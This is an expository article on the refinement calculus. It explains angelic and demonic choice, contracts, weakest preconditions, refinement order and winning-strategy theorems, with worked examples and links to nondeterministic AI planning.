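# Angelic nondeterminism and refinement games as models of goal-directed choice

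## What refinement, contracts and the two kinds of choice are

The refinement calculus is a mathematical theory of how to prove that a computer program does what its specification requires, and how to change the program without losing that correctness. Ralph-Johan Back began it in Finland in the late 1970s. Back and von Wright (1997) extended it from programs to contracts in *Refinement Calculus*. Their contracts are program-like texts that set out which moves each agent may make, in what order, and which agent is responsible for each condition. An agent can be a person, a computer or a process inside a computer, as long as it can choose.

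One of the agents has a goal, and everyone and everything else counts as its environment. Back and von Wright treat the agent and its environment as players in a game. The agent's choices are *angelic*, meaning it makes them to reach the goal. The environment's choices are *demonic*, meaning Back and von Wright assume they will go as badly for the agent as possible. Proving a contract correct means proving that the agent has a winning strategy, one that reaches the goal whatever the environment does.

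### States, goals and specifications

A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, given by the value of every variable. With two variables, x and y, one possible state is x = 3, y = 5. Running a program changes the state. For example, the assignment x := x + 1 (let x become x + 1) changes this state to x = 4, y = 5. A variable can also stand for a robot's position or an account's balance, but the modelled world contains only what somebody has put into the variables, and proofs in the theory cover nothing else.

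A *goal*, or postcondition, is the set of final states that count as success. For example, "x is at least 10" is a goal that many different final states satisfy. A *specification* combines a goal with a precondition, which is a condition on the starting state. *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (Back, 1980) gives the example of a program that must compute a power without a built-in power operation. The precondition is that X and Y are whole numbers, with X at least 1 and Y at least 0, and the goal is z = X^Y. A program meets this specification if it produces the right z from every starting state that satisfies the precondition. From any other starting state, the program may do anything, including crash or run forever.

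In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1975) worked backwards from a goal to find all the starting states from which a program is sure to reach it. This set is the *weakest precondition* of the program S for the goal q, written wp(S, q). If the program is the assignment x := x + 1 and the goal is x ≥ 10, Dijkstra's rule for assignments is to replace every x in the goal with the new value, x + 1. That gives x + 1 ≥ 10, or x ≥ 9. From x = 9 the program ends with 10 and succeeds; from x = 8 it ends with 9 and fails. The condition x ≥ 20 would also guarantee success, but it isn't the weakest precondition because it leaves out starting values, such as x = 12, from which the program also succeeds.

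Dijkstra's definition also requires the program to stop, so a program that runs forever reaches no goal. Tony Hoare's earlier logic of programs, on which Dijkstra built, ruled out wrong results but allowed a program to run forever without producing a result.

### Two readings of an open choice

A program is *nondeterministic* if its text leaves some step open, so that the same starting state can lead to different runs and perhaps to different results. It is then unclear whether the program is correct when at least one run is good or only when all of them are.

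The nondeterministic automata that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott introduced in 1959 accept an input if at least one possible run ends in success, even if other runs fail. Floyd's *Nondeterministic algorithms* (1967) applied the same idea to programming. As Apt and Olderog (2022) explain in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, Floyd added an instruction choice(t), which picks a whole number from 1 to t, and labelled every point where a program can stop as a success or a failure. Only runs that end in success count as computations of the program.

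One of Floyd's examples is the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. For each column in turn, the program picks a row with choice(8) and fails if the new queen shares a row or diagonal with an earlier one. There are 8^8 ways to make the eight choices, almost 17 million, and the runs that do not fail give exactly the solutions. The program does not specify how to find a good row. In *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, Barman, Bodík and colleagues revived Floyd's operator as an aid to writing programs and described it as one that "divines" a suitable value.

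A real machine cannot foresee which choices will succeed, so it has to search for them. Floyd showed how to mechanically convert a program with angelic choices into an ordinary one that backtracks. When placing queens, the converted program tries a row, carries on, and returns to try another if it gets stuck. Angelic choice cannot always prevent failure, and *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) defines it as avoiding failure *whenever possible*. For example, no choice of rows can place three queens on a three-by-three board without one attacking another.

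Dijkstra read open choices the other way, counting a program as correct only if *every* run it allows reaches the goal. In the language of the 1975 paper, a programmer writes several alternatives, each with a condition, and the machine may run any alternative whose condition is true. To set m to the larger of x and y, one alternative is m := x on the condition x ≥ y, and the other is m := y on the condition y ≥ x. If x and y are both 4, both conditions hold and either alternative may run, but m becomes 4 either way. In another of Dijkstra's programs, which finds the position of the largest value in a list, the result can vary. Given the list 2, 5, 5, it may end at the second position or the third, and both answers are right.

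In *Demonic Nondeterminacy*, a tribute to Dijkstra, Misra (2003) recalls thinking it "complete madness" to make programmers plan for the worst possible choice at every step. Hoare's lectures on communicating processes changed his mind. A process that waits for messages from several others can't control which message comes first, so its code has to give the right result for each of them, and then no one has to foresee which choice will turn out well.

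Later writers called Floyd's kind of choice angelic and Dijkstra's kind demonic. Back and von Wright introduce the subject with a small program that adds either 1 or 2 to x. The table gives the starting values from which the program is sure to reach each of three goals, depending on whether the choice is angelic or demonic.

| Goal | Starts that work if the choice is angelic | Starts that work if the choice is demonic |
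|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 and 1 | none |
| x is 1 or 2 | −1, 0 and 1 | 0 |
| x ≥ 10 | 8 and above | 9 and above |

Suppose the choice is between adding 1 and adding 2, and an agent wants to reach 2. If the agent chooses, it can start at 0 and add 2. If the environment chooses, no starting number guarantees a result of 2, because starting at 0 could give 1 and starting at 1 could give 3.

Demonic choice does not require malice because, as Back and von Wright point out, the other agents may simply have different priorities. An agent that wants certainty and cannot influence them must still prepare for the worst. The theory also does not require real randomness or free will. Designers of large systems deliberately hide the inner workings of each component from the rest, and behaviour that depends on hidden information looks arbitrary from outside even when fixed rules fully determine it.

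An agent in an environment it does not control faces both kinds of choice at once, but Dijkstra's rules did not allow the angelic kind. Under one of these rules, a program that is sure to reach each of two goals is sure to reach both together. This holds for demonic choices but fails when the agent chooses between adding 1 and adding 2. From x = 0, it can reach x = 1 or x = 2, but not both in the same run. A theory with both kinds of choice has to give up this rule, but it can keep the weaker rule that if the agent can reach a goal from some starting state, it can also reach any easier version of that goal from there.

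*On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (Back, 1978), a doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, extended Dijkstra's weakest preconditions into a calculus for comparing programs. *A Lattice-theoretical Basis for a Specification Language* (Back and von Wright, 1989) added angelic and demonic choice together, using lattice theory, a branch of the mathematics of orderings. *Games and Winning Strategies* (Back and von Wright, 1995) modelled two-person games in a language of this kind and adapted a standard rule for proving loops correct to prove that a strategy is a winning one. Back and von Wright's 1998 book set out the whole system.

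### Replacing a program without losing a guarantee

The refinement calculus takes its name from stepwise refinement, a programming method that Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth developed. Programmers begin with a rough version of a program and replace its parts with more definite ones until a machine can run the result. If every step preserves correctness, the finished program is correct by construction. But according to Back (1980), in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, a revised version of the thesis, the steps are often far from trivial, which makes them hard to judge by intuition. The method therefore needed an exact definition of when a replacement is acceptable.

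By Back's definition, a new program *refines* an old one if it satisfies every specification that the old one satisfied. Anyone who relied on a guarantee of the old program can therefore rely on the same guarantee from the new one.

The power program shows how much freedom this leaves. Back's first version is a loop containing the instruction "decrease v while preserving the equation u^v · z = X^Y", which no machine could run as it stands. Here v is the part of the exponent still to be dealt with, and z holds the answer once v reaches 0. One way to carry out the instruction is to multiply z by u and subtract 1 from v. When v is even, another way is to square u and halve v. To compute 2^10, a version that only subtracts goes round the loop ten times, while one that halves v when it is even and subtracts 1 when it is odd goes round five times. Neither version behaves in all the ways the original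 instruction permitted. Both are still refinements, because they decrease v and preserve the equation, and the rest of the program depends only on that.

*Equivalence* is much stricter than refinement. Two programs are equivalent if they satisfy exactly the same specifications, that is, if each refines the other. Back considered requiring the old and new programs to have identical input-output behaviour, but dismissed this as "clearly too restrictive in many cases". Suppose a component sets x to an unspecified digit from 0 to 9. Back and von Wright count x := 3 as a refinement of it, because a user who can cope with any digit can cope with 3. The reverse replacement is unacceptable, because a user may depend on the 3. Or suppose the old program crashes on negative numbers and the new one gives an answer. The behaviour has changed, but no guarantee has been lost, because there was none for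 negative numbers.

In the 1980s, Misra and Mani Chandy put this freedom to practical use by writing a single algorithm with many choices left open, then restricting those choices in different ways to suit different kinds of computer. One proof covered every version that met a fairness condition (roughly, that it did not neglect any available step forever). This worked because the open choices were demonic, and taking options away from the environment cannot hurt the agent. The same is not true of the agent's own choices, because an agent with fewer options may no longer be able to reach its goal.

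The distinction between refinement and equivalence matters to anyone who wants to use proof to decide which changes to a self-improving program to accept. Such a program rewrites its own code or writes its successor, and a person or a checking program must approve each change. A rule requiring equivalence would accept a faster way of getting the same results but reject any change that made the program succeed where it used to fail, which excludes most of what people would call improvement. A rule requiring refinement would allow the program to gain abilities while preserving every guarantee it already met, through any number of accepted changes.

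The protection covers only what the specifications state, though. If they describe only final states, a refinement may use ten times the memory, or reach the goal by steps that nobody thought to forbid. A proof of refinement also does not show that the new program is better. Back and von Wright leave it to others to check whether it is faster or improved in any other way.

Applying these ideas to artificial intelligence means treating an AI system as the agent and its decisions as angelic choices. Floyd's operator picks a winning value whenever one exists, but a real system has to find that value with limited time and knowledge. Barman and colleagues warn that proving that good choices exist for every input does not guarantee that any deterministic program can make them. This raises the questions of whether the contract model can express an AI system choosing well, and what a proof about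 its choices guarantees when a real system, rather than an angel, has to make them.

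## Writing an agent and its environment as a contract

Writing a contract takes five decisions: which variables make up the state, which moves can change them, which agent makes each move, which agent is responsible for each condition along the way, and which final states count as success. A small routing problem shows how these decisions work together.

An online service runs on two servers, numbered 0 and 1, and exactly one of them is up. A router has to send a request to that one. The variable y holds the number of the server that is up, and x holds the number of the server to which the router sends the request, so the goal is x = y. The router can set x but not y, which depends on power supplies, maintenance and anything else that can take a server down.

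That leaves the order of the moves. If the servers settle into their state before the router acts, the contract is

(y := 0 ⊔ₑ y := 1) ; (x := 0 ⊔ᵣ x := 1)

The semicolon means "then", and ⊔ offers a choice between the moves on either side. The small letters show who chooses: e for the environment and r for the router. Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright use such labels in *Reasoning About Interactive Systems* when several agents share a contract. A plain assignment such as x := 0 needs no label, because its effect is the same whoever carries it out. The goal stays outside the contract, so an analyst can test the same contract against many goals.

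### Conditions and who answers for them

Contracts can also contain conditions, of two kinds. An *assertion*, {g}, is a condition that the agent must meet. If g is true, nothing happens and the agent carries on, but if g is false the agent has broken the contract. Back and von Wright give this example:

x := 1 ; (x := x + y ; {x > 1} ⊔ x := x + z) ; y := x − 1

When y is 0 or less, the agent breaks the contract by taking the first alternative, because x is then at most 1. It can still finish without breaking the contract by taking the second alternative instead, which contains no assertion.

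An *assumption*, [g], is a condition that the agent may rely on. If g is false, the agent has no further obligations and counts as having satisfied the contract, because it is not at fault. In a contract between several agents, each condition or choice is labelled with the agent that makes it.

A contract can repeat itself by including its own name. In X = (x := x + 1 ; X ⊔ skip), where skip means doing nothing, the agent keeps adding 1 to x until it decides to stop, so x can end at any whole number from its starting value upwards. The agent could also continue forever, so Back and colleagues make one agent responsible for ending each repetition. That agent breaks the contract if the repetition never ends.

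### Taking sides

The labels disappear once the analyst decides whose goal matters. The analyst picks one agent, or a group with a common goal, and writes its choices as ⊔ and everyone else's as ⊓. From the router's side, the contract becomes

(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1) ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1)

We can drop the labels on conditions too. If our side breaks the contract, the other side is released from it, so an assertion by one side has the same effect as an assumption by the other. Without labels, {g} is a condition our side must meet and [g] is one the other side must meet.

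Any number of agents reduces to two in this way. *Refinement Calculus as a Theory of Contracts* (Back, 2010) describes analysing a contract from the point of view of any participant or coalition to find out which goals they can achieve by following it.

Merging the opponents into one is harmless because an agent that wants certainty has to succeed against every combination of their choices, including the one they would pick if they were conspiring. Merging allies, however, assumes that they can coordinate. Suppose a technician decides which server to keep running and also wants requests to get through. The technician's choice is then angelic too, and the agent and the technician can always achieve x = y, whichever moves first, provided the second knows what the first did. If they cannot communicate, they may still end up with x = 0 and y = 1, and treating them as a single agent hides this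 risk.

A technician who has never heard of the router belongs on the demonic side, along with power cuts and worn-out disks, because the router cannot influence them. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) also classifies choices by control, contrasting demonic choices by an outside agent, such as a scheduler, with angelic choices under the programmer's control. A designer can also put an AI component on the demonic side and then prove that the rest of the system works whatever the component chooses.

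### The weakest precondition of each construct

Once each choice is assigned to the agent or the environment, each construct has a rule for calculating wp(S, q), the set of starting states from which the agent can make S end in the goal q. Choices among many possible next states also need a relation R that lists which next states the chooser may pick from each current state. Back and von Wright write {R} if the agent picks and [R] if the environment does. For example, {x := n | n > x} lets the agent replace x with any larger number n.

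| Contract | What happens | Starting states from which the agent can enforce q |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | x takes the value of e | those where q holds with e in place of x |
| {g} | our side must meet g | those where g and q both hold |
| [g] | the other side must meet g | those where g is false or q holds |
| S ; T | S, then T | wp(S, wp(T, q)) |
| S ⊔ T | the agent chooses S or T | wp(S, q) ∪ wp(T, q), the states in either set |
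| S ⊓ T | the environment chooses S or T | wp(S, q) ∩ wp(T, q), the states in both sets |
| {R} | the agent picks a next state that R allows | those where at least one allowed state is in q |
| [R] | the environment picks a next state that R allows | those where every allowed state is in q |

If R allows no next state, the agent loses at {R} because it has no legal move, and wins at [R] because the environment has none.

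The difference between the two kinds of update can be large. Back and von Wright calculate that if the environment replaces x with any number greater than x + y, the agent can guarantee the goal x > y only when x starts at 0 or above. If the agent chooses the number instead, it can reach the goal from every starting state by picking a large enough one.

Suppose the goal is x ≤ 10 and the condition is x ≥ y + 2. If the condition is an assertion, written {x ≥ y + 2}, the agent succeeds only if both inequalities hold. If it is an assumption, written [x ≥ y + 2], the agent also succeeds whenever the condition fails. For example, it wins from x = 20 and y = 19 even though x is still 20 and the goal is not met. Wins of this kind need a separate check.

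The rule for a sequence works backwards from the end. Let x and y be whole numbers from 0 up, and take the contract x := x + y ; y := y + 1 with the goal x ≥ y. Before the second assignment, x ≥ y + 1 must hold. Before the first, x + y ≥ y + 1 must hold, which simplifies to x ≥ 1. So the contract reaches the goal whenever x starts at 1 or more.

Working backwards depends on *monotonicity*, which Back and von Wright prove for every contract built from these constructs. The meaning they give a contract is therefore a *monotone predicate transformer*, a function that takes each goal to a set of starting states and never drops a state from that set when the goal gets easier. Verification tools still use this mathematics. *A Taxonomy of Predicate Transformer Monads for Specifying Monadic Programs* (Pribisova, Li and colleagues, 2026) names F* and Loom among the frameworks that use weakest preconditions,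 and starts from the same monotonicity condition.

The constructs are also enough to express ordinary programming instructions. "If x ≥ 0 then S, else T" becomes

{x ≥ 0} ; S ⊔ {x < 0} ; T

Here the agent appears to have a choice, but taking the branch whose condition is false would break the contract. Back and von Wright show that [x ≥ 0] ; S ⊓ [x < 0] ; T has the same meaning, except that the environment is the one forced to take the branch whose condition is true. Who chooses makes no difference when exactly one condition is true, but it does matter in Dijkstra's programs, where several may be true at once. Back and von Wright translate these programs as an assertion that at least one condition holds, followed by a demonic choice between the alternatives. If the choice is angelic instead, the result resembles a menu where the user picks from the items available at that moment.

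### Moving first and moving second

The table is enough to settle the routing problem. When the environment moves first, the router's contract in the notation for updates is

[y := y′ | y′ = 0 or 1] ; {x := x′ | x′ = 0 or 1}

The calculation begins with the last move, which belongs to the router. The router can succeed if either 0 or 1 equals y, which is always true. It can therefore reach the goal x = y whatever the environment chose earlier, so wp for that goal contains all four states. In logical terms, for every y there is an x with x = y.

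Now let the router commit itself before the servers settle:

{x := x′ | x′ = 0 or 1} ; [y := y′ | y′ = 0 or 1]

The environment now moves last, so the router is safe only if x equals both 0 and 1. This is impossible, so wp is empty. The formula is now "there is an x such that for every y, x = y", which is false. The router may still succeed by luck when it moves first, but it cannot be certain of success. When it moves second, its success depends on being able to read y before choosing x, which is an assumption built into the formula.

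These two contracts also show why the theory needs predicate transformers. All four combinations of x and y can occur under either contract, so a model that only listed the possible final states for each starting state would give both contracts the same list, even though the router always wins under one and never under the other. Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Dunne explain in *Angelic Nondeterminism in the Unifying Theories of Programming* that a plain relation between starting and final states cannot capture both kinds of choice at once. They instead relate each starting state to *sets* of final states.

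Dijkstra's rule about reaching two goals together holds for contracts whose only choices are demonic, but angelic choice breaks it. A matching rule about reaching one goal or another holds for contracts whose only choices are angelic, but demonic choice breaks it. For example, when the router moves second, it can enforce "y is 0 or 1" but neither y = 0 nor y = 1. Pribisova and colleagues still sort predicate transformers by these two properties, which they credit to Back and von Wright.

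### Clients, servers and hidden information

Whether a choice is angelic or demonic depends on the side the analyst takes, and a program that uses another program's services illustrates this well. Back and von Wright describe a user, the client, who asks a system, the server, for a square root:

{x, e := x₀, e₀ | x₀ ≥ 0 and e₀ > 0} ; [x := x₁ | −e ≤ x − x₁² ≤ e]

The user picks a number x₀ and a precision e₀, and the system returns some x₁ whose square is within that precision of x₀. If the user enters 2 with precision 0.01, the system may answer 1.414 or 1.412. The contract doesn't require the root to be positive, so the system may also answer −1.414, and no input guarantees the user a positive answer.

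For someone programming the server, the roles are reversed. The user's choice of input is demonic because the programmer doesn't control it, and the choice of answer is angelic. The server must have a good answer for every permitted input. The programmer may assume x₀ ≥ 0, because the user has to meet that condition. Without it, a user could enter −1 with precision 0.5, and the answer would have to be a number whose square lies between −1.5 and −0.5, which no real number satisfies.

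The two halves fit together when the caller asserts what the server assumes. In an example from Back and colleagues, the procedure that sets a text field's length assumes that the new length is within a maximum, and any program calling it must assert the same. By the rules in the table, {p} ; [p] reaches q exactly when p holds and either p is false or q holds, which simplifies to p and q. This is the rule for {p} alone, so the server's assumption has no further effect once the caller has met the condition.

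Changing sides turns a contract into its *dual*, which exchanges ⊔ with ⊓ and curly brackets with square ones. Back and von Wright show that the other side can enforce a goal from exactly those states where our side cannot enforce the opposite goal. When the router moves second, it can enforce x = y from every state, so the environment can enforce x ≠ y from none. If the router moves first, the environment can always enforce x ≠ y by bringing up the other server. Clients and servers seldom want opposite things, though. In the square-root contract, both sides can enforce an answer within the chosen precision.

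Hidden information can make a server that runs on fixed rules look as if it is choosing. Back and von Wright regard hidden information as the basic source of nondeterminism in computer systems, though a choice may also depend on random natural events or on timing that the other agents do not know. Cavalcanti and colleagues describe demonic choice as a common way to model information hiding, and as a way to mark the options that a specification leaves to the programmer.

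Adding the hidden information to the state can remove the demonic choice. Suppose the servers follow a timetable, with server 0 up in even-numbered hours and server 1 in odd-numbered ones. If the state leaves out the time, the router has to prepare for either value of y. Adding a variable t for the hour turns the environment's choice into the assignment y := t mod 2 (the remainder when t is divided by 2). A router that can read t then wins even if it moves first, by setting x to t mod 2. The servers behave the same in both models, but the guarantee changes because the second model includes more of what determines their behaviour.

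### The order of contracts

Back and von Wright order contracts by refinement. They write S ⊑ T when T is at least as good as S for the agent, meaning that wp(S, q) is a subset of wp(T, q) for every goal q.

Under this order, contracts form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a least upper bound, or join, and a greatest lower bound, or meet. The join of S and T is S ⊔ T. It is at least as good as either, since the agent can pick whichever it needs, and every contract at least as good as both is also at least as good as S ⊔ T. The meet is S ⊓ T, the best contract that S and T are both at least as good as. Giving the agent another option therefore moves a contract up the order or leaves it in place, and giving the environment another option moves it down or leaves it in place.

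The bottom element is *abort*, or {false}, a condition that the agent can never meet. Its weakest precondition is empty for every goal. The top element is *magic*, or [false], an assumption that always fails and so always releases the agent. Its weakest precondition contains every state, even when no final state satisfies the goal. *Programming Interfaces and Basic Topology* (Hancock and Hyvernat, 2005) describes abort as a resource with which nobody can achieve anything, and magic as one with which somebody could accomplish even the impossible. No programmer can implement magic, but Back and von Wright keep it because it simplifies calculations, as imaginary numbers do in mathematics.

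A choice between a statement S and either abort or magic reduces to one of the two options. If the agent can choose between abort and S, it can ignore abort, so abort ⊔ S = S. If the environment has that choice, the agent can guarantee nothing, so abort ⊓ S = abort. If the environment can choose between magic and S, it will not choose magic, which would break the contract, so magic ⊓ S = S. If the agent has that choice, it can always win by choosing magic, so magic ⊔ S = magic.

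The routing contract in which the router moves second refines the one in which it moves first. When it moves second, the router can still enforce any goal it could enforce by moving first, because it can make the same choice of x and ignore y. The reverse does not hold, because the router can enforce the goal x = y only when it moves second.

### One move each

In a long contract, the agent and the environment may take turns many times. Back and von Wright's normal form theorem shows that the agent can always enforce the same goals in a contract with only one move each. Every monotone predicate transformer that their logic can describe equals {P} ; [Q] for some relations P and Q. The agent first picks a set of final states that it can enforce, and then the environment picks one state from that set.

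To prove this, let P link each starting state to every set of outcomes that the agent can enforce from there under S, and let Q link each set to its members. Under {P} ; [Q], the agent can enforce q exactly when some set it can enforce under S lies inside q. If there is such a set, then by monotonicity the agent can also enforce q, which contains that set, under S. Conversely, if the agent can enforce q under S, it can pick q itself. The two contracts therefore succeed from the same starting states for every goal.

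In the routing problem, when the router moves second, it can enforce four smallest sets of outcomes. They correspond to always choosing 0, always choosing 1, matching y, and doing the opposite of y. The router picks one of these sets, such as the one containing x = y = 0 and x = y = 1, and the environment then chooses which of its two outcomes occurs. When the router moves first, it can enforce only two smallest sets, one with x = 0 and one with x = 1, and each contains an outcome in which the request goes to the wrong server.

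The normal form puts the agent's move first even when the environment moves first in the original contract. This is possible because the agent now chooses a response to each value of y rather than a single value of x. The theorem does not make it easier to find out what the agent can enforce, since P already contains the answer. The number of subsets also grows quickly, from 16 for the four states of the routing problem to more than a million for 20 states.

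Hancock and Hyvernat offer a more practical form for programs that use a service. The agent picks a command, rather than a set of outcomes, from those available in the current state, and the environment picks one of the permitted responses. At a cash machine, the state is the balance as the customer sees it, a command might be a request to withdraw money, and a response might be that the service is unavailable. The customer can reach a goal in one exchange if there is some command for which *every* permitted response leads to a goal state. The machine can do so if every command has *some* permitted response that leads to a goal state.

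## Calculating which goals the agent can enforce

The rules for weakest preconditions identify the states from which an agent is sure of reaching its goal, but they contain no players, turns or moves. Back and von Wright therefore also describe how the agent and its environment play a contract as a game, and they prove that the game and the calculation identify the same states.

### Playing a contract

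A *configuration* of the game consists of the current state and the part of the contract that the players have yet to carry out. The agent moves when the next instruction is S ⊔ T or {R}, and the environment moves when it is S ⊓ T or [R]. A *play* is a sequence of configurations that starts with the whole contract, follows the rules, and ends when nothing remains to carry out. In one play of the routing problem, the environment brings up server 1 and the router picks it, which ends the play.

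A player who has to move but has no legal move loses immediately. At an assertion {g}, the agent leaves the state unchanged if g is true and has no legal move, and so loses, if g is false. An assumption [g] works the same way for the environment. The agent wins a play if the environment gets stuck or if the final state is in the goal.

Every play of a contract without loops ends, because each move leaves less of the contract to carry out, but there may be no limit on how long a play can be. In one of Back and von Wright's examples, the agent chooses any whole number n, and the environment must then make n + 1 moves. A game that repeats in a loop also needs a proof that the repetition ends.

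A *strategy* gives the agent a move for every configuration in which it is the agent's turn. The move depends only on the current configuration, so the agent has to see the whole state but doesn't have to remember how it got there. A strategy is *winning* for the goal q from a given state if the agent wins every play that starts in that state and follows the strategy.

### A small game solved backwards

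Back and von Wright illustrate this with a game on a whole number x. The move inc replaces x with a larger number no greater than 2, and is legal only if x is at least 0. The move dec replaces x with a smaller number no less than −2, and is legal only if x is at most 0. The environment makes the inc moves and the agent makes the dec moves. The game is A ⊓ B, where

A = [inc] ; ({dec} ⊔ [inc])

B = ({dec} ⊔ [inc]) ; {dec}

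The environment first picks A or B. Under A, the environment increases x, and then the agent either decreases x or makes the environment increase it again. Under B, the agent makes that choice first and then must decrease x. The goal is for x to end at −2 or 2.

| Part of the game | Starting values from which the agent can enforce "x is −2 or 2" |
|---|---|
| {dec} | −1 and 0 |
| [inc] | every whole number except 0 |
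| {dec} ⊔ [inc] | every whole number |
| A | every whole number |
| B | every whole number except 1 |
| A ⊓ B | every whole number except 1 |

With {dec}, the agent can move to −2 from −1 or 0. With [inc], the agent succeeds from every whole number except 0, where the environment may pick 1. From 1 the environment has to pick 2, and from any other number it has no legal move and loses. At least one of the two statements therefore works from each whole number, so {dec} ⊔ [inc] works from all of them, and so does A.

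Since B ends with {dec}, the move before it must leave x at −1 or 0. From 0, the agent can ensure this by decreasing x to −1. From any number other than 0 and 1, it can win by leaving the move to the environment, which has no possible move. Neither option works from 1.

Back and von Wright's calculation gives x = 0 as the only starting value from which the agent can win. Its last step omits the starting values from which the environment has no legal move, which count as wins for the agent under their rules. From −1, for example, the environment gets stuck at once under A, so the agent wins even though x is still −1, which isn't in the goal. The error doesn't affect the plays they discuss, which all start at 0.

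The agent wins three of the eight possible plays from 0. In one, the environment picks A and raises x to 1, and the agent leaves the next move to the environment, which has to raise x to 2. In another, the environment picks B and the agent lowers x to −1 and then to −2. But if the agent lowers x straight to −2 under B, it loses even though −2 is a goal value, because B requires another decrease and none is legal.

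A winning strategy from 0 is therefore to leave the choice to the environment under A and to lower x by one each time under B. In the third winning play, the environment picks A, raises x to 2 at once, and then gets stuck. The agent can avoid all five losing plays, so they don't matter.

### Why the game and the calculation agree

Back and von Wright's winning strategy theorem establishes that, for every contract S, goal q and starting state, the agent has a winning strategy for q from that state exactly when the state is in wp(S, q).

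The proof begins with single moves and works up to longer contracts. At {R}, [R] and S ⊔ T, the agent can win under exactly the conditions in the rules for wp. To win at {R}, it picks an allowed state in q. At S ⊔ T, it chooses an option for which it has a winning strategy and follows that strategy.

A choice by the environment takes more work. To win S ⊓ T, the agent needs a winning strategy for S and another for T, and it has to merge them into one rule. S and T can lead to the same configuration, where the two strategies may give different moves. Back and von Wright first remove each strategy's instructions for configurations that cannot arise while the agent follows it. If the strategies still give different moves for some configuration, the agent can win from there with either strategy, so the merged rule may use either move. Every play ends, so the agent can't keep switching between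 the strategies forever without winning.

For S ; T, the agent plays S to reach a state in wp(T, q), then follows a strategy that wins T from that state. This also requires merging strategies, one for every state the agent might reach.

If there are finitely many strategies to merge, the agent can list them and always use the first one that covers the current configuration. But the environment may have infinitely many options, and S may lead to infinitely many states. For the general case, Back and von Wright use the *axiom of choice*, the set-theory principle that one can select a member from each of infinitely many non-empty sets even without a rule for selecting them. This proves that the merged strategy exists but gives no method for finding its moves, so a designer could prove that an agent can win and still not know what it should do.

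### The goals within reach of one state

The weakest precondition wp(S, q) is the set of starting states from which the agent can enforce the goal q. Back and von Wright's *choice semantics* instead gives, for each starting state, the family of all goals that the agent can enforce from there. A goal q is in a state's family exactly when the state is in wp(S, q), so each version determines the other. The family for S ⊔ T is the union of the families for S and T, and the family for S ⊓ T is their intersection.

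In the game with inc and dec, the family for x = 0 consists of every set that contains both −2 and 2. The agent can therefore ensure that x ends at −2 or 2, but the environment decides which by picking A or B. The agent also cannot enforce "x is −1 or 1". From x = 1 the family is empty, as it is for abort. From every whole number other than 0 and 1, the family contains all goals, even the empty set, as it does for magic.

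Refinement has a simple form here. T refines S exactly when every state's family under T includes its family under S.

The same mathematical object appears in other research as the *up-closed multirelation*, which Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, credits Rewitzky with introducing in 2003. A multirelation links each state to sets of states. It is up-closed if a state linked to some set is also linked to every set that contains that one, which is monotonicity again. Mamouras describes an up-closed multirelation as a two-round game, which matches the normal form in which each player moves once.

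Neither the families nor the weakest preconditions record what happens along the way. Back and von Wright give two contracts that show this:

(x := 1 ⊔ x := 2) ⊓ (x := 1 ⊔ x := 3)

x := 1 ⊔ (x := 2 ⊓ x := 3)

The environment moves first in the upper contract and the agent moves first in the lower one. In both, the agent can enforce a goal exactly when the goal contains 1 or contains both 2 and 3, so the calculation does not distinguish the two games. A designer who cares about how the game reaches an outcome, as well as the outcome itself, has to include that in the model, either with assertions between the moves or with a variable that records what has happened.

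### "The agent can force" in AI planning

Research on AI planning uses the same division between the agent's choices and the environment's. The *situation calculus* is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In its standard form, every action has only one result, which doesn't suit a robot that may drop the block it is trying to lift. In *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (2021), De Giacomo and Lespérance split an action with several possible results into the agent's action and the environment's reaction, which together determine a single result.

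In one example, an agent starts at position 0 on a track. Its forward action moves it one or two positions, and the environment decides which. Its backward action always moves it back one position, but is available only at positions above 0. The agent can enforce the goal of reaching position 1 by going forward once, then going back once if the environment has moved it to position 2.

*Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) describes a standard way to calculate such answers. The calculation starts with the set of goal states and adds every state from which the agent has a move that leads into the set however the environment responds. It repeats this step until no more states can be added. On the track, the set starts with position 1. Position 2 is added in the first round, because going back leads to 1. Position 0 is added in the second, because going forward leads to 1 or 2, which are both in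 the set by then. The final set is called the *winning region*, and the agent can force the goal exactly when it starts there. In a finite game, the calculation also produces a strategy, since each state is added because of a particular move.

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) formally defines what an agent can force. A situation counts as a success if the strategy stops there and the goal holds, or if the strategy gives a possible action after which every reaction leads to a success. The definition uses the smallest set of situations that meets these conditions, which excludes strategies that might keep acting forever without reaching the goal.

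In their example, an agent drives from location 11 to location 13, and any leg may cause a flat tyre. The short route goes through location 12, which has no spare, so a flat on the way there would strand the agent. This route is a *weak plan*, one that works if the environment cooperates. A *strong plan*, one that works however the environment reacts, is to drive through 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares, and repair any flat before moving on. Banihashemi and colleagues' printed rule for this strategy sends the agent only to unvisited places with spares. It needs an exception for the last leg, because 13 has no spare and the agent would otherwise wait at 22 forever.

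Unlike contracts, De Giacomo and Lespérance's situation calculus model requires the environment to have at least one possible reaction to every action the agent can perform. The agent therefore cannot win through the environment getting stuck, as it can in the game with inc and dec.

They also assume that the agent and the environment take turns. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, drop this assumption, because customers may place any number of orders before a coffee-serving robot can respond. They let a designer state goals about a whole run in the temporal logic LTLf. Their method builds a finite game from the agent's program, tracks how much of the goal the run has satisfied, and calculates a strategy.

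### What the calculation costs

Mamouras studied programs that contain loops, choices by both players, yes/no tests, and basic actions whose effects are given as assumptions, such as "adding 1 to an even number makes it odd". The question is whether these assumptions guarantee that the agent can run the program from any state satisfying p so that q holds if the program ends. Mamouras proved that this problem is complete for exponential time, so an algorithm can answer every such question in time exponential in the question's length, and no algorithm can avoid exponential time on all of them.

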